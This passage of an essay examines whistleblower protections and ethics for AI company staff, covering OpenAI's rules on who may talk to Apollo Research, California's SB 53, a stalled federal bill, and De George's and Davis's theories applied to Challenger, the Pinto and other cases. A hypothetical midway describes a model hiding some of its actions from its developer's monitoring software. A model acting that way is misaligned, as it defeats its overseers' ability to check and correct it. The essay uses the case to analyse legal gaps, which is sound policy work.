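The agreements count against the strongest version of the researchers' suspicion, that OpenAI wanted to get rid of outside evaluators. They fit better with a narrower suspicion, that it wanted to control which employees talk to the evaluators. OpenAI keeps a list of employees approved to speak with Apollo Research. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. Mowshowitz quotes a further condition that Apollo cannot publish what it learns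 from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

These rules protect OpenAI from rumor and careless disclosure, and they make it clearer to staff what they may do. They also mean that an employee who is not on the list cannot warn Apollo's team in any detail without OpenAI finding out. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list.

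When NPR described the new program on November 18, it recalled the firings but reported no lawsuit or formal complaint by the three.

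## What the law protects, from BART to the AI companies

When BART fired its three engineers in 1972, American law gave them little protection. Employers could generally dismiss workers "at will", meaning at any time and for any reason or none, unless a contract, a union agreement or one of a few statutes, such as the ban on racial discrimination, prohibited it. Because BART settled, no court decided whether engineers deserved an exception.

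Since then, courts have let some workers sue over firings that violate public policy, and legislatures have protected people who report dangers in particular industries.

### Exceptions made by judges

George Geary sold steel pipe for United States Steel. He thought a new product was dangerous, told his superiors, and then took the warning to a vice president. The company withdrew the pipe and fired him. In *Geary v. United States Steel Corporation* (1974), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court assumed his story was true and still held he had no claim.

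In *Tameny v. Atlantic Richfield* (1980), California's Supreme Court let a worker sue for damages over his claim that the company had fired him for refusing to help fix gasoline prices illegally. In another California case, *Green v. Ralee Engineering* (1998), an inspector who had complained internally about defective aircraft parts could sue because federal aviation rules covered those parts. Both claims relied on public rules that already existed.

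A worker with no such rule to cite is in a weaker position. Grace Pierce, a research physician in New Jersey, objected to testing a drug on people because it contained saccharin, which she thought might be harmful. In *Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical* (1980), the state's Supreme Court accepted that a professional code could sometimes express public policy, but ruled against her because it saw only a difference of medical opinion. Many AI researchers who warn about a model would face the same objection. New York's highest court refused in 1983 to make any exception, and the legislature passed a whistleblower law the next year.

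### Statutes for dangerous industries

Congress protected nuclear workers who report safety problems in 1978, aviation workers in 2000, public transit workers in 2007 and car industry workers in 2012. The Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds' *Survey of Federal Whistleblower and Employee Protection Statutes* also lists laws on consumer products, antitrust and finance. Typically, a fired worker complains to the Department of Labor and must show that the report contributed to the dismissal. The employer must then prove by "clear and convincing" evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have fired the worker anyway.

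Most of the classic engineers would have some protection today:

- The transit law covers reports of hazardous conditions to anyone with authority to investigate them. The BART engineers could argue that a member of the board had that authority. Bruder's call to his professional society would fall outside the law.
- A statute on defense and NASA contractors protects reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, including reports to the NASA officials who oversee the contract. It would cover what Thiokol's engineers told Marshall, but not Boisjoly's and Ebeling's interviews with NPR.
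- The car law protects employees who tell their employer or the Department of Transportation about defects or breaches of safety standards. Frank Camps's memos fit it well. Harley Copp's talks with a magazine writer do not.
- LeMessurier had no employer to fear. An engineer on his staff who went to the city could now rely on New York's general whistleblower law.

Congress is still adjusting the contractor rules. According to the Congressional Record, a bill that the House took up in 2026 would protect contractors' staff from reprisals ordered by federal employees. Newsroom America lists a bill of the same name on the House floor schedule for November 30.

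None of these laws protects people because they went to a reporter. They also work by industry, and Congress has passed none for AI.

### How AI fell through the gap

In May 2024 news broke that OpenAI was pressing departing employees to sign broad agreements or lose equity they had already earned. Bullock and Arnold (2025) explain in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that the agreements would have barred former staff from ever criticizing the company, even over facts already public. OpenAI apologized and promised not to enforce the terms.

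Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, refused to sign. He risked losing nearly $2 million, according to Sayidali and colleagues, and OpenAI backed down only after press coverage. No statute clearly prohibited OpenAI from threatening him with that loss.

In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that ordinary whistleblower protections "focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked companies to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organization, and not to punish people who went public after other channels had failed. They accepted that companies could protect trade secrets.

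The letter was right about the law that mattered most to its signers. California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects employees who report a breach of the law to the government or to a suitable person inside the company, but not those who report a danger that breaks no law. Some staff had other protection. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026), by two whistleblower lawyers, notes that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act covers employees of publicly traded companies who report fraud on investors. The act will matter more as AI developers sell shares to the public, but it doesn't protect employees who report only a danger to the public.

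### The new laws, provision by provision

The table compares the main protections now available to AI staff with the leading federal bill.

| Law | Who may report | What they may report | To whom | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees responsible for critical safety risks; any employee, for breaches of law | A specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk"; breaches of SB 53 | State attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate | Court orders during the case, attorney's fees |
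| New York's general law | Current and former employees, individual contractors | Breaches of law; a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | A supervisor or public body | Reinstatement, back pay |
| Illinois's general law | Employees | Breaches of law; a substantial and specific danger to employees or the public | A supervisor or government agency | Reinstatement, back pay, damages |
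| EU whistleblower directive, as applied to the AI Act | Workers, contractors, shareholders, trainees and others | Breaches of the AI Act | A company channel or an authority; the public, on conditions | Set by national law |
| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | Current and former employees and contractors | Breaches of federal law; failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger; security lapses | Regulators, the attorney general, Congress, a manager | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages |

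SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which regulates large AI developers, and a similar Illinois law take effect at the start of 2027, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). Employees in both states will then be able to report breaches of these laws under the general laws in the table. The EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2, 2026, and the EU's AI Office had opened a reporting channel for AI before then.

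The federal bill has stalled. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with the Democrat Chris Coons. The Office of Senator Chris Coons' *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) lists two more sponsors from each party. PolicySoup's tracking page, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, still lists the bill in the committee that received it the day it was introduced. In June 2026 Grassley and Coons proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. As of early December 2026, Congress had enacted neither version. The bill will lapse when the new Congress sits in January, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

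#### Who counts as an insider

Under SB 53, any employee can report a breach of law, but only a "covered employee", someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, can report a catastrophic risk that breaks no law. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that the scope of this definition is unclear. It could include everyone who works on information security or only part of the safety team. Jacob Coxon, who trained models at Anthropic, would probably not have been covered under the narrower reading. Neither reading covers contractors, although frontier AI developers often use them to test models.

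#### How bad the danger must be

*Labor Code section 1107*, as published by Public.Law, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also cause the harm in one of a few ways, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, committing a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. LawAI objects that an employee who expects 49 deaths has nothing to report under this definition, and notes that New York's law has no such minimum.

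Bullock and Arnold describe an imaginary company whose new model can carry out cyberattacks costing tens of millions of dollars. The company releases it with weak safeguards and misstates its test results. They wrote before SB 53 passed and doubted that an employee who reported this would have any legal protection. Under SB 53, the danger itself wouldn't count as a catastrophic risk, because the damage falls far below $1 billion. But the law forbids large developers to make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so an employee who reported the misstatement could be protected if it concerned a risk of that size.

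The federal bill sets no minimum number of deaths. It uses the phrase "substantial and specific danger" from the law that protects federal employees. A federal appeals court listed the factors for judging such a danger in the 2010 case of Teresa Chambers, a police chief who told a newspaper that she had too few officers. The factors are how likely the harm is, how soon it may occur, and how serious it would be. Harm that could happen only under speculative or improbable conditions does not qualify.

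Boisjoly's warning would easily pass this test because he named the part that could fail, how it could fail, and a launch scheduled for the next morning. Evan Hubinger's estimate of the risk of extinction concerns a far worse harm, but outsiders can't check it and the date is vague. Bullock and Arnold expect that the law probably won't protect highly speculative fears. Sayidali and colleagues answer that courts have never required employees to wait for a catastrophe before speaking. Both points are correct, since the test can protect an employee who reports a small, concrete danger without protecting one who reports an enormous, uncertain one.

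The EU's whistleblower directive protects reports of legal breaches, not of dangers. But the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so a developer that ignores a danger may be committing a breach. The directive mainly helps people working in Europe, and a researcher in San Francisco would struggle to enforce it.

#### Who may hear the warning

Bloomberg Government wrote that SB 53 stops companies from using confidentiality agreements to keep staff from speaking publicly. The statute's text on FindLaw is narrower. It forbids contracts that prevent disclosures to the recipients it lists, which do not include the public. Only the European directive protects people who go public. They must usually have reported the breach first and seen no adequate response, unless they reasonably believe that the public is in imminent danger or that reporting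 to the authorities would be useless or bring retaliation.

SB 53 also requires large developers to run an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must update the person who made the report every month and share reports with officers and directors every quarter, leaving out anyone a report accuses. Under such a rule, Boisjoly's July 1985 memo would have reached Thiokol's directors before the launch. LawAI warns that companies may be able to work out who sent an anonymous report, and that nothing explicitly forbids them from trying.

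A warning that reaches the government may also achieve little. LawAI notes that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a developer has broken no law, and that no federal agency has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks.

#### What a fired employee can win

SB 53 divides the burden of proof between employee and employer as the industry statutes do. A court can order temporary relief while the case continues, and must consider the effect of the dismissal on other employees. LawAI thinks an employee who wins would also get damages, but a Bloomberg Government article criticizes the law for not explicitly providing for them. The state's penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000, a trivial sum for a company with more than $500 million in revenue.

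The federal bill offers double back pay, but that may not cover what an employee at these companies loses. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, cite self-reported figures that put an Anthropic engineer's median pay at about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57 percent of it in equity. If a court left equity out, a year's back pay would be about $240,000 to $312,000. Double that is $480,000 to $624,000, or roughly one ordinary year's pay. An employee who had also lost shares worth millions, as Kokotajlo might have, would still be far worse off.

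### A redacted finding sent to an outside evaluator

Suppose a safety researcher in California finds that a new model hides some of its actions from her company's monitoring software. She thinks her managers are playing this down. She writes a two-page summary that leaves out code and technical details, and sends it without permission to an outside evaluator the company has hired. The company fires her two weeks later.

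SB 53 probably covers her, because she works on safety. It may also cover her finding, because the law counts a model deceiving its developer as a critical safety incident if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk. But it doesn't protect her disclosure, because the evaluator is not the attorney general, a federal authority or anyone inside the company. For the same reason, California's general law doesn't protect it, and the New York and Illinois laws wouldn't either. The directive would help only if the company had appointed the evaluator to run its internal reporting channel, which European law allows.

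The federal bill would not help her either. A later House discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, goes further on auditing but has the same gap. The draft, by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would make large developers hire licensed independent auditors and give them access to staff and unredacted records. The auditors would be largely immune from lawsuits. But the draft's whistleblower section does not list them among the people to whom an employee may safely report.

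The law would protect her if she sent the same two pages to the attorney general, provided the danger is large enough. Sending them to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests AI models, would probably also be protected, although SB 53 never defines "federal authority". If she had first reported the finding to her manager, that report would be protected, and the company would have to prove that it fired her for the email to the evaluator and would have done so even without the report. It might well succeed, since it could use the email as evidence.

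Redacting the summary weakens any claim that she gave away trade secrets, but it does not make the disclosure lawful. A 2016 federal law grants immunity to people who reveal trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected breach of law. It does not mention evaluators. The example differs from Korbak's account of his dismissal by OpenAI, since he says talking to METR was his job. An employee whose company authorized the conversation could argue that she broke no rule, but these statutes still would not protect her as a whistleblower.

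The evaluator who receives the summary has no protection against the developer either. Gitau and colleagues point out that evaluators usually work for their own organization, so the developer isn't their employer. If one of them reports the finding to the government, the developer can cut off the organization's access.

### Amendments that critics propose

Gitau and colleagues support the federal bill but want to close this gap by protecting anyone to whom a developer has given access to a non-public system under a written agreement. That would cover the evaluator but not the employee who emails one, because evaluators would still not be on the list of recipients. Their proposed protection for public disclosure might help her, but only if she had already reported internally or to the authorities and nothing had happened, if the danger was imminent, or if she reasonably thought official channels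 were futile.

They also want to delete the words "failure to appropriately respond". As the bill stands, an employee who reports a danger would also have to show that the company handled it badly, and the company could defend itself by pointing to almost any response. Thiokol had set up a seal task force, and a lawyer could have called that an appropriate response right up to the launch.

Their other proposals respond to pressures particular to AI companies. They would count lost equity as back pay and treat the withdrawal of a visa sponsorship as retaliation. They would also fine companies up to 1 percent of worldwide revenue and presume that any dismissal within 90 days of a report was retaliation unless the employer showed otherwise.

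Gitau and colleagues call direct disclosure to the public unprecedented in American law. That is true for private employees under the statutes described here, but federal employees already have some protection when they talk to reporters. In 2015 the Supreme Court sided with Robert MacLean, an air marshal fired after telling a reporter about a plan to cut protection on some flights. Congress could extend a limited version of that rule to AI staff.

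Sayidali and colleagues add that the bill helps only people who have already spoken. It would make a silencing agreement unenforceable, but an employee who doesn't know that may still obey it. They want Congress to copy a Securities and Exchange Commission rule that makes imposing such an agreement an offense in itself.

### What employers stand to lose

Developers' worries about secrets reaching rivals or attackers apply even to a redacted summary, because an employee may misjudge what is sensitive. Bullock and Arnold, who favor the federal bill, accept that an overly broad law could let disgruntled employees hand technical secrets to competitors. They think the bill avoids this by limiting disclosures to government officials and people inside the company. The narrow list of recipients, which leaves the researcher in the example unprotected, is therefore partly deliberate.

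A 90-day presumption would create another problem. An employee who expects to be fired for poor work could file a report first and force the company to justify the dismissal. The proposal would let the company rebut the presumption, but even employers with good records could do so only after an expensive dispute. SB 53 partly addresses this problem because its temporary court orders do not stop a developer from disciplining someone for unrelated conduct.

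Developers also dislike having to follow different rules in each state. In December 2025 President Trump signed an order meant to block state regulation of AI. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the Obernolte-Trahan draft, which would stop states from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models but would leave general laws alone. New York's and Illinois's whistleblower laws would survive, but SB 53's whistleblower protections might not.

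It is unclear what AI staff would get in exchange. The draft defines an "AI violation" as a breach of federal law only, which would bring back the gap criticized in the 2024 letter. But it also protects disclosures described in the federal employees' statute, including those about substantial and specific dangers. If courts applied that cross-reference to private companies, the draft would protect warnings about dangers that break no law, and at a lower threshold than California's. If they did not, Californian safety researchers could lose protection they have now.

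Protecting whistleblowers burdens developers less than most AI regulation does. Bullock and Arnold note that the federal bill requires companies only to refrain from retaliation, and that some prominent opponents of heavy AI rules reacted favorably to SB 53's whistleblower provisions. By mid-2025, they had seen no substantial industry opposition to the federal bill. Its failure to advance has more to do with Congress than with industry. Saxena reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) that 11 AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September.

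## Two theories of when an insider should go public

Whistleblower statutes determine which disclosures an employer may not punish, but they leave employees to decide whether they ought to speak. American statutes give almost no protection to private-sector employees who go to the press. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2022), public disclosure raises more ethical questions than a report to a superior or a supervisory authority, and many writers assume that it needs a justification. An employee who goes public breaks a confidence, and her colleagues may lose their jobs over a danger that turns out not to exist.

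Philosophers have two main theories of what could justify going public. Under the harm-prevention theory, the reason to speak is that doing so can be expected to prevent harm. Under the complicity-avoidance theory, the reason is that the employee's own work would otherwise contribute to a wrong. The textbook *Engineering Ethics* presents both theories in the same chapter as its account of Roger Boisjoly and the Challenger disaster.

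### De George's five conditions

The philosopher Richard De George developed the harm-prevention theory in a 1981 paper on the Ford Pinto. He thought writers on engineering had begun to expect engineers to be moral heroes. He argued that engineers in large companies must do their jobs well and report safety problems to their managers, but usually have no duty to insist that the managers agree. He therefore held that engineers have a duty to go public only under strict conditions.

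Lee, in *DeGeorge's Conditions*, reprints the original wording. Engineers may go public about a product's safety if

- the product will do serious and considerable harm,
- they have made their concerns known to their superiors, and
- they got no satisfaction and then used every channel inside the company, including the board of directors.

They have a duty to go public only if, in addition,

- they have documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that they are right and the company is wrong, and
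- there is strong evidence that publicity will in fact prevent the harm.

The steps inside the company give managers a chance to fix the problem or show the engineer her mistake. The Ethics Centre's *Corporate whistleblowing* paraphrases De George as saying that whistleblowing is "not clearly justifiable" if the employee has skipped her supervisor. The evidence condition protects the company from false alarms. The condition about success protects the employee, and CIO Wiki derives it from the more general rule that people need not make huge personal sacrifices for even the important interests of others.

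Many teachers use a looser version. TU Delft's *When is whistle blowing morally required?* credits this version to De George, though it closely follows a restatement by his critic Michael Davis. In it, an employee doesn't have to use every internal procedure if the danger to others, or the risk to herself, makes that unreasonable. She needs "good reason to believe" that disclosure will probably prevent the harm at reasonable cost, instead of strong evidence that it will. The difference is large for someone in Boisjoly's position, who had less than twelve hours and no way to convene Thiokol's board.

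### Davis's three objections

Davis (1996) argued in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* that De George's theory does not fit what is known about actual whistleblowers. He would have accepted a few exceptions, but he saw so many that they seemed "to swamp the rule".

He called one objection the paradox of burden. The harm-prevention theory relies on a common moral idea, which Ethics Sage's *When should you blow the whistle* describes as an obligation to prevent serious harm to others when doing so requires little sacrifice. A passer-by who can pull a child out of a shallow pond must do it, even if it ruins her shoes. But whistleblowers usually sacrifice far more. Bouville (2007), in *Whistle-blowing and morality*, cites interviews by the sociologists Joyce Rothschild and Terance Miethe, in which two-thirds of whistleblowers had lost their jobs or had to retire, and 84 percent had suffered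 severe depression or anxiety. Such interviews probably overstate the typical harm, because they are unlikely to include employees whose warnings worked quietly. Still, if the duty exists only when rescue requires little sacrifice, most of the people whom teachers hold up as examples did not have it.

The paradox of missing harm concerns disclosures that expose a wrong without preventing an injury. For example, nobody may be in danger any longer when an employee reveals that her company has falsified its records. Davis argued that calling the falsification itself a harm stretches the word until it means little more than "moral wrong".

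The paradox of failure is that whistleblowers seldom prevent the harm they warn about. An employee who knows this history would rarely have strong evidence that going public would work, so she would rarely have a duty to try. Davis thought this was the wrong result, because people admire many whistleblowers who failed and think they did what they should have done.

Davis also doubted that De George could explain how whistleblowing can be permissible without being a duty. Suppose an engineer has met De George's first three conditions but has weak evidence and little hope of success. If she goes public, she will certainly damage her employer and probably won't help anyone. It is hard to see why a theory about preventing harm should permit this. De George could answer that the public has an interest in hearing a serious concern even when the engineer cannot prove it, but his five conditions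 don't include that reason.

### Davis's six conditions

Davis proposed that the duty comes from the employee's own part in the wrong. She must reveal what she knows to the public, or to a suitable representative of it, when six conditions hold:

- What she would reveal comes from her work for an organization.
- She is a voluntary member of that organization.
- She believes that the organization, though legitimate, is engaged in serious moral wrongdoing.
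- She believes that her work will contribute to the wrong, more or less directly, if she does not publicly reveal what she knows.
- She is justified in both beliefs.
- Both beliefs are true.

None of the six conditions mentions physical harm, the chances of success or the company's internal channels. Internal channels still matter indirectly, because the employee's work no longer contributes to the wrong if a manager corrects it.

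This answers all three paradoxes. People may have to make heavy sacrifices to stop doing wrong themselves, even where they would not have to do so to stop someone else. A bookkeeper who discovers that she has been preparing fraudulent accounts can't keep doing so just because she needs the salary. The wrong does not have to injure anyone. And an employee who speaks out stops contributing to the wrong even if nobody listens.

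Davis supported this with the claim, quoted by Oxford University Press, that whistleblowers "are generally deeply involved in the activity they reveal". In at least 90 percent of the cases in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026), a paper on designing a whistleblower program for the AI industry, the whistleblower was an employee of the organization that did wrong. This gives Davis only some support, because employees may have no part in the wrongdoing, as with a payroll clerk at a polluting factory. The figure shows that whistleblowers usually have inside knowledge, which we would expect under either theory.

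### Boisjoly's testimony as the test case

Davis tested his theory on Boisjoly's testimony to the Rogers Commission, because everyone agrees on the main facts and most people think Boisjoly did right. He chose the testimony rather than Boisjoly's warnings before the launch. By the time Boisjoly testified, the seven astronauts were dead and NASA had stopped flying, so on Davis's reading there was no harm left to prevent.

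*Post-Disaster Treatment*, Boisjoly's own account, describes the pressure he was under. He had about two hours to prepare notes for the closed hearing on February 14, 1986, while Thiokol's publications department made formal charts for the managers' version of events. After he testified, the company named him coordinator of the seal redesign, but a senior executive had secretly ordered that he be isolated from NASA.

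Most of Davis's conditions are easy to apply here. Boisjoly learned what he knew on the job and worked at Thiokol by choice. He believed that the company was trying to mislead the government about the causes of a fatal accident, which is a serious wrong even if it injures nobody. The least obvious condition concerns his own work. Thiokol's account of why it had approved the launch relied on the work of its seal experts, including Boisjoly. If he had kept quiet, his work would have helped make a misleading story believable.

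Boisjoly's testimony may not have been whistleblowing, since the commission had asked for it. But *Inspiring Others to Ethical Action*, from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, applies the word to someone who contradicts his managers' account in a lawful forum. That seems right for Boisjoly, because he could decide how much to volunteer even though he did not choose to appear.

### Replies on De George's behalf

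Kline (2006) argues in *On complicity theory* that all three paradoxes come from misunderstanding De George's theory or misreading the famous cases, such as Challenger and the Pinto.

There is a good reply to Davis's point about missing harm. The commission's job was to find out what had gone wrong so that the shuttle could fly again. If it had believed that Thiokol's engineers all supported the launch, NASA might have redesigned the joint without changing how managers overrode engineers, and the next crew would have been in danger. The harm here is the death of future astronauts, so the reply doesn't stretch the meaning of the word. Challenger is therefore a poor example for Davis, though his point still holds in other cases, such as a company that lies about a product it has already withdrawn.

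De George's possible reply about burden is weaker. He could say that he never limited the duty to rescues that are easy for the rescuer, since his 1981 conditions do not mention what the employee stands to lose. But Bouville objects to exactly this omission, complaining that De George separates optional from obligatory whistleblowing without considering the person who will lose the job. The phrase "at reasonable cost" in the looser version helps, but it doesn't specify whose cost counts or how much is reasonable.

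The business ethicists Hoffman and Schwartz (2015) re-examined De George's theory in *The Morality of Whistleblowing*, when American law protected far more whistleblowers than it had in 1981. On a harm-prevention theory, better protection should make the duty to speak more common, because it makes speaking less risky and gives the employee an authority to report to. In California today, a safety researcher who can report a catastrophic risk to the attorney general would have a stronger duty to speak than one who has to rely on a journalist. The law matters much less on Davis's theory, because an employee must stop contributing to a serious wrong whether or not a statute protects her.

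Bouville accepts neither theory. He thinks that whistleblowing is a personal choice and that calling it a duty hides this. He also thinks it is inconsistent to call whistleblowers heroes and say that they only did what they had to. He invites anyone who blames a silent employee to sell their own house and belongings and send the money to people who are starving, which he says would save more lives than any whistleblower has. Almost nobody does this. The argument is a problem for De George's theory, which treats the employee as someone able to rescue strangers. It does not work against Davis's, because the person who keeps their house did not cause the famine, whereas an engineer who keeps quiet may be helping to build the thing that kills people.

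### Objections to complicity

Kline's main objection to Davis is that the complicity theory cannot explain why governments encourage and protect whistleblowers, even though a disclosure can damage a company's reputation, put its staff out of work and lose its shareholders money. He argues that people accept these losses because whistleblowers prevent worse ones, and would hardly accept them just to give some employees a clear conscience. The statutes fit his view, since most of them apply a test of substantial danger, regardless of whether the employee contributed to it.

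Davis could reply that he was describing an individual's duty, which may have a different basis from public policy. Courts protect witnesses because trials need evidence, but a witness should tell the truth for other reasons too. This reply works, but it limits his theory to individual duty. Anyone writing a whistleblower law would still need De George's kind of argument.

Another problem is that an employee may be able to end her complicity without helping anyone. An engineer who quietly resigns from an unsafe project stops contributing to it, and the public remains in danger. Davis required disclosure, but if only her own contribution matters, it is not obvious why resigning is not enough. Requiring both beliefs to be true also produces odd results. If the National Institute of Standards and Technology is right that Citicorp Center never needed strengthening against corner winds, an engineer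 who believed the tower was unsafe in August 1978 may have had no duty to say so, although she had good reason to think she did.

Others have developed the complicity theory for government. Boot (2019), in *Obligatory whistleblowing*, bases civil servants' obligation to disclose government wrongdoing on it.

### A duty that comes with the job

The political philosophers Emanuela Ceva and Michele Bocchiola base the duty to blow the whistle on the employee's role. Their survey *Theories of whistleblowing* (2019), which uses the intelligence leaker Edward Snowden as its example, divides theories into two families. Some treat whistleblowing as an extreme last resort for an individual with a conscience. Others treat it as an ordinary duty of people who hold positions in an organization and must answer to one another for how they use them. Ceva and Bocchiola think the two can be combined, but their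 book *Is Whistleblowing a Duty?* argues for the second approach. *Whistleblowing, or the resistance to institutional wrongdoing from within* (Bocchiola and Ceva 2021) adds that an organization's members should be its main overseers, by regularly examining and correcting their own institution.

This approach helps with the case of Dennis Gioia, Ford's recall coordinator, which the other theories don't cover. De George's conditions apply to someone who has identified a danger, and Davis's to someone who believes a wrong is going on. Gioia saw the reports of burned Pintos without reaching either conclusion. But his job was to look for safety problems, so he had a duty to examine the reports more critically than he did, whatever he believed. The approach also fits Tomek Korbak, who defended his contacts with the outside evaluator METR by saying that talking to METR was his job at OpenAI.

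Critics of this approach worry that if reporting colleagues becomes routine, people will stop trusting one another. *Whistleblowing and complicity in normative theorizing on political corruption* argues, against a related theory of public office by Ceva and Maria Paola Ferretti, that whistleblowing should remain a last resort and that people lower in a hierarchy carry less responsibility for a wrong because they have less power to resist it. Another difficulty is that these theories fit public institutions best. A government agency has a public mandate that its staff can hold it to, while Thiokol's employees had a contract. Frontier AI developers fall in between, because they publish safety commitments that their staff could treat as a mandate, but the companies can rewrite them.

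Another view, mentioned in an Oxford University Press publication, is that whistleblowing is justified whenever it increases people's autonomy. This view explains well what was wrong with the Citicorp cover story. Tenants who did not know about the bolts could not decide for themselves whether to come to work on a windy day, and that is true even if the tower was safe. But nearly any leak gives somebody new options, including a leak of trade secrets to a competitor, so the view needs a limit that protects legitimate secrets.

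### Both theories applied to the six cases

The first table applies De George's conditions in their strict 1981 wording. Challenger appears twice because Boisjoly's choice before the launch differed from his choice afterwards. LeMessurier had no employer to defy, so the Citicorp entry concerns an engineer who knew of the flaw and could have told the tenants.

| Possible or actual disclosure | Serious harm ahead? | Superiors told? | Internal channels exhausted? | Convincing documents? | Likely to work? | Result under De George |
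|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART: the three engineers go public after the board's vote | Probably | Yes | Yes | Partly | Uncertain | May speak, no clear duty |
| Challenger: Boisjoly goes over NASA's booster managers before launch | Yes | Yes | No, too little time | Disputed | Uncertain | May speak only under the looser wording |
| Challenger: Boisjoly testifies | Only on later flights | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Uncertain | Depends on whether later flights count |
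| Citicorp: an engineer tells the tenants | Yes | No known objection | No | Yes | Probably | Must object internally first; then perhaps a duty |
| Pinto: Harley Copp talks to lawyers and a magazine | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Plausibly | May speak, probably a duty |
| Anthropic: Jacob Coxon's post | In his view | Not reported | Not reported | No | Doubtful | Permission unclear, no duty |
| OpenAI: the three researchers' open letter | Possibly | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Close to permission, no duty |

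The second table applies Davis's conditions to the same people.

| Possible or actual disclosure | Knowledge from work? | Voluntary member? | Serious wrong? | Own work contributes? | Beliefs justified and true? | Result under Davis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | Yes | Yes | Debatable | Yes | Largely | Probably a duty |
| Challenger, before launch | Yes | Yes | Debatable | Yes | Largely | Unclear |
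| Challenger, testimony | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Duty |
| Citicorp | Yes | Yes | Yes, the false assurance | Only if she helped with it | Yes | Duty for some |
| Pinto | Yes | Not after 1976 | Yes | Past work only | Mostly | Duty while at Ford, unclear later |
| Anthropic | Partly | Resigned that day | In his view | Past work only | Disputed | Unclear |
| OpenAI | Yes | Not after the firings | Disputed | Doubtful | Unproven | No clear duty |

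Several of these entries are judgment calls, and someone who knows the cases well could change a few. A "no" also means different things in the two parts of De George's theory. Meeting his first three conditions is enough to make going public permissible, but he didn't claim that it is always wrong without them. He wrote that the other two conditions "have to be fulfilled" for there to be a duty, so a "no" on either one means there is no duty.

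De George expects engineers to go as far as the board before they go public, and BART is the clearest case of an employer punishing engineers for doing that. The three engineers lost their jobs for approaching a director. De George's conditions do not cover their secrecy or the lie they told afterwards. In his theory, whether they had a duty to go further depends on how likely outsiders were to act. The state's reviews later led to real changes in the train control, but the engineers could not have known in February 1972 that they would.

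De George's theory, at least in its looser form, seems the better guide to the Challenger case before the launch, when the danger was hours away and the crew did not know about it. Davis's theory depends on whether Boisjoly believed his managers were doing something morally wrong. He thought they had decided badly but accepted their right to decide, which is different from believing they had committed a wrong. Strangely, Davis's conditions therefore give an engineer who respects her managers' authority less of a duty to warn the crew than one who despises them.

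#### An employee whose own work is harmless

Hundreds of people could have told Citicorp's tenants the truth. On Davis's theory, a welder who repaired the joints at night had no duty to speak, because his work made the building safer and contributed almost nothing to the deception. LeMessurier had a duty to speak because he had supplied the story about new wind data, and so did the acting building commissioner, who repeated it to reporters. De George's theory treats the welder and the commissioner alike if each has good evidence and has first objected to the people in charge.

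Here Davis's result seems too lenient. If the welder had known that a storm was coming and that nobody had warned the tenants, most people would think he should say something because the tenants were in danger. Davis's theory doesn't rule this out, since it only describes when complicity creates a duty and a person can have other duties, but it gives the welder no guidance.

OpenAI's three researchers worked on making models safer, so it is hard to see how their work contributed to a wrong. But a company can point to its safety staff to reassure regulators and customers. If the researchers came to believe that their work mainly made a reckless program look careful, Davis's theory would apply to them. They do not make that claim in their letter.

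#### Someone who has already resigned

Leaving the company has opposite effects in the two theories. De George's duty depends on the danger, which continues after an employee leaves. The duty may even grow stronger then, because she no longer has a job to lose. Copp, who had left Ford, could help Richard Grimshaw's lawyers in 1977 at much less risk than an engineer still working there. A former employee can no longer use internal channels, so it is fairer to ask whether she used them while she was there.

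Read strictly, Davis's conditions cover only a current member of the organization whose work will contribute to the wrongdoing unless she speaks. They do not apply to Copp in 1977 or to Coxon, who announced his resignation and his warning together. That seems too generous to people who leave. Coxon spent three years helping to make models more capable, and his work remained useful to his employers after he left. A more convincing version of the theory would count past work whose effects continue, and resigning quietly would not be enough for anyone who had contributed a great deal.

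Even on that version, Coxon's duty would depend on whether he was right that the companies were doing something seriously wrong. That doesn't require him to be right that AI will kill everyone. If racing to build superintelligence exposes people to an unacceptable risk without their consent, the companies do wrong by taking that risk, even if nothing bad happens. Applying De George's theory requires estimating the harm itself, and convincing documents are especially hard to obtain for a danger with no record of past failures.

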